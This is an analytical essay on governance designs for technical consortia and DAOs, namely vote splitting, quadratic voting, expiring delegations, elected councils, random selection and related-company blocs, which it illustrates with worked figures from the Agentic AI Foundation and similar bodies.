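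Ordinary software could probably handle either version for a consortium with a few hundred members. The result matters more for a body with millions of voters, where the system might have to use an approximate answer and members would have to trust whoever chose the approximation.

### Splitting a vote among several delegates

Partial delegation lets a voter split a vote, for example by giving half to one person and a quarter to each of two others. This makes caps easier to apply. It may also reduce concentration without caps, though the only evidence comes from 0x.

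Splitting votes among several delegates helps little if everyone picks the same few famous ones, and it doesn't stop owners from giving delegates instructions. An owner who pays five delegates can tell them all how to vote, and the records will then show voting power as less concentrated than it is.

If the AAIF's Gold representative could split their board vote, it could reflect disagreement among the 50 Gold members. If 30 favored a proposal and 20 opposed it, the representative could cast 0.6 of a vote for it and 0.4 against. Gold members would still have only a ninth of the board's votes, but the minority among them would no longer lose all its influence.

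### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on a proposal costs more tokens or credits than the last. People can put more votes behind the decisions they care about, but dominating a decision is expensive.

If the AAIF weighted votes by the square root of each member's fee, and every Silver member paid $5,000, the Platinum tier's share of the vote would fall to 12 percent and the Silver tier's would rise to 34 percent. One company would have to pay about $1.6 billion to get a majority, compared with $13.4 million when each dollar carries one vote.

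The company could undo most of this by using subsidiaries. Registering 570 of them as small Silver members at $5,000 each would give it a majority for $2.85 million, less than it would need without the quadratic rule. The Agentic AI Foundation sets its Silver fees by the worldwide headcount of the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries that disclosed their connection to a large company would pay $75,000 each. But 148 of them would then be enough for a majority, at a total of $11.1 million. Charging subsidiaries more isn't a sufficient defense, so the foundation would have to count them as one member.

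Quadratic voting can fail even when everyone's identity is known, because members can cooperate. Suppose two companies have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different proposal. A company that spends all its credits on its own proposal gets 10 votes. If both companies instead spend 50 credits on each proposal, each proposal gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes, which is 41 percent more for the same number of credits. Larger groups gain more, so quadratic voting gives an advantage to the members who are best at organizing allies.

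Combining square-root weighting with delegation requires deciding whether to take the square root before or after adding up the delegated tokens. The table uses the earlier example of ten thousand people with 20 tokens each and an investor with 15 million.

| Rule | Delegate of the 10,000 holders | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 200,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Square root of each holder's tokens, then delegation | 44,721 | 3,873 |
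| Delegation, then square root of the total | 447 | 3,873 |

In the second row, the small holders outvote the investor, but all their power goes to one delegate, so a rule meant to weaken the rich produces a super-voter. In the third row, the small holders lose 99 percent of their votes if they delegate, so they have a strong reason to vote themselves and copy the delegate's ballot. Neither order is simply right, and a body would have to decide whether it worries more about wealthy holders or popular delegates.

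In the 2025 experiment on describing political videos, participants had somewhat more confidence in quadratic voting, but they couldn't form subsidiaries or delegate.

### Letting delegations expire

Most DAO delegations last until the holder changes them. When holders forget, lose interest or lose access to their accounts, their delegates keep the votes. If delegations expired every year, delegates would have to win them again.

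Suppose a delegate attracts 100 new votes a year. If nobody ever withdraws, she has 1,000 after ten years. If delegations expire annually and half of the holders renew each time, her total levels off just under 200, so new delegates could catch up with her much sooner.

The evidence that expiry helps is indirect. At Uniswap, an expiry date would have returned the votes the treasury lent out, and those held by the large delegate who never voted, without anyone having to campaign for it.

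However, large owners who delegate to themselves would be unlikely to forget to renew. If one owner has 30 percent of the delegated votes and renews, while only 40 percent of the other votes are renewed, that owner's share rises to 52 percent. Expiry could also leave more DAOs unable to reach their quorum.

A narrower rule would avoid some of this harm by ending only delegations to people who have stopped voting. This would return unused votes to their holders without affecting anyone whose delegate is active. It wouldn't limit an active super-voter, though, so the choice depends on whether idle votes or accumulated votes are the bigger problem.

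For seats, fixed terms have the same purpose, though neither the AAIF's Platinum seats nor MCP's lead maintainers have them.

### Elected councils

An elected council automatically limits the voting power a candidate can gain from popularity. A candidate with 42 percent of the votes gets one seat, as does a candidate with 11 percent. If the five delegates became a council with one vote each, the HHI would fall from 0.265 to 0.20, and each member would have 20 percent of the Banzhaf index. A majority would require at least three members.

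Electing a council doesn't offset unequal ownership if votes are weighted by stake. If voters can each support five candidates for five seats, an owner with 51 percent of the stake can fill all five. Proportional rules help because any group with more than a sixth of the votes can be sure of one seat, but the 51 percent owner would still get three, a majority. Councils therefore work best when voters start out equal and delegation is the main cause of concentration.

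They also give up a central advantage of liquid delegation. Delegators can withdraw their votes from a delegate at any time, but voters normally have to wait until the next election to replace a council member. A recall procedure like the IETF's would restore some of that control.

A council also checks power better when the people it represents elect it than when an existing board picks its members, as the PyTorch Foundation's board does for the lower tiers.

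### Choosing members by lot

With random selection, popularity does not affect who wins a seat. Each member's expected share of the seats equals its share of the names in the draw. The IETF's nominating committee is chosen this way, except for a limit on seats per employer.

If the AAIF drew its nine board members at random from its 253 paying members, an average board would have seven Silver members and two Gold. The chance that no Platinum member got a seat would be 75 percent. Power would be far less concentrated, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might leave a foundation that decided the budget for their projects without them. Drawing three members from each tier would avoid this and still end the Platinum majority.

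Small panels can also be unrepresentative by chance. If 30 percent of the eligible members want to weaken a security requirement, they have about a 10 percent chance of a majority on a panel of nine. A larger panel reduces this risk. Drawing a new panel for each decision limits the effect, because a faction that wins a majority by chance then controls only one result.

Lotteries, like caps, need verified identities. A company that secretly registered 50 small subsidiaries at the AAIF for $250,000, less than one Platinum fee, could expect between one and two of the nine places. A DAO could draw tokens instead of accounts, which would remove the advantage of splitting tokens across accounts. But an owner with 42 percent of the tokens would then have a 31 percent chance of filling at least five of nine places, even though 42 percent isn't a majority in an ordinary vote.

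Members chosen by lot may also know little about the subject and depend on permanent staff or on the companies that wrote the proposal. The IETF reduces this problem by drawing only from experienced participants and asking them to choose leaders, which takes less technical knowledge than writing a protocol. A safety board that had to judge a new model would struggle more if its members were chosen entirely at random.

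### Subsidiaries, investors and suppliers

Knowing who the voters are doesn't guarantee that they vote independently. IBM owns Red Hat, and both are Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation. If both vote in the election for the Gold seat, one corporate group has two ballots. This resembles one person holding two wallets, except that Red Hat's ownership is public.

Charters differ in how strictly they limit the board seats that related companies can hold. As written, the PyTorch Foundation's rule on subsidiaries doesn't cover two sister companies with the same parent. The charter of LF Edge (2021), another Linux Foundation fund, covers any set of related companies and allows them one board representative between them. It makes an exception for an employee who represents the technical committee, so a company can still have two people on the board.

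Such rules also miss investors who own less than half of a company's shares. Amazon and Google have large investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. If each investor voted with the company it had invested in, the AAIF's nine seats would form one bloc of three, one bloc of two and four independent votes. The HHI would rise from 0.11 to 0.21, and the two blocs together would have a majority. The higher figure is a worst case, since some of these companies also compete with each other, while the lower one assumes that all nine members vote independently.

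Suppliers can have influence without owning shares. Many AI companies rent their computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and might not want to oppose them. Suppose the 50 Gold members chose their own representative from two candidates, and ten of them always voted for a large supplier's candidate. If the other 40 voted by coin flip, that candidate would win 92 percent of the time. Real members don't vote by coin flip, but the example shows how much influence a bloc of one fifth can have when the others aren't organized.

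Dependence is harder to define in a charter than ownership. A consortium could ask members to declare their largest suppliers and investors, and could publish how each member voted. Researchers could then check whether dependent members vote with their supplier more often than other members do. This check would need some contested votes, as would a similar check on a16z's delegates at Uniswap.
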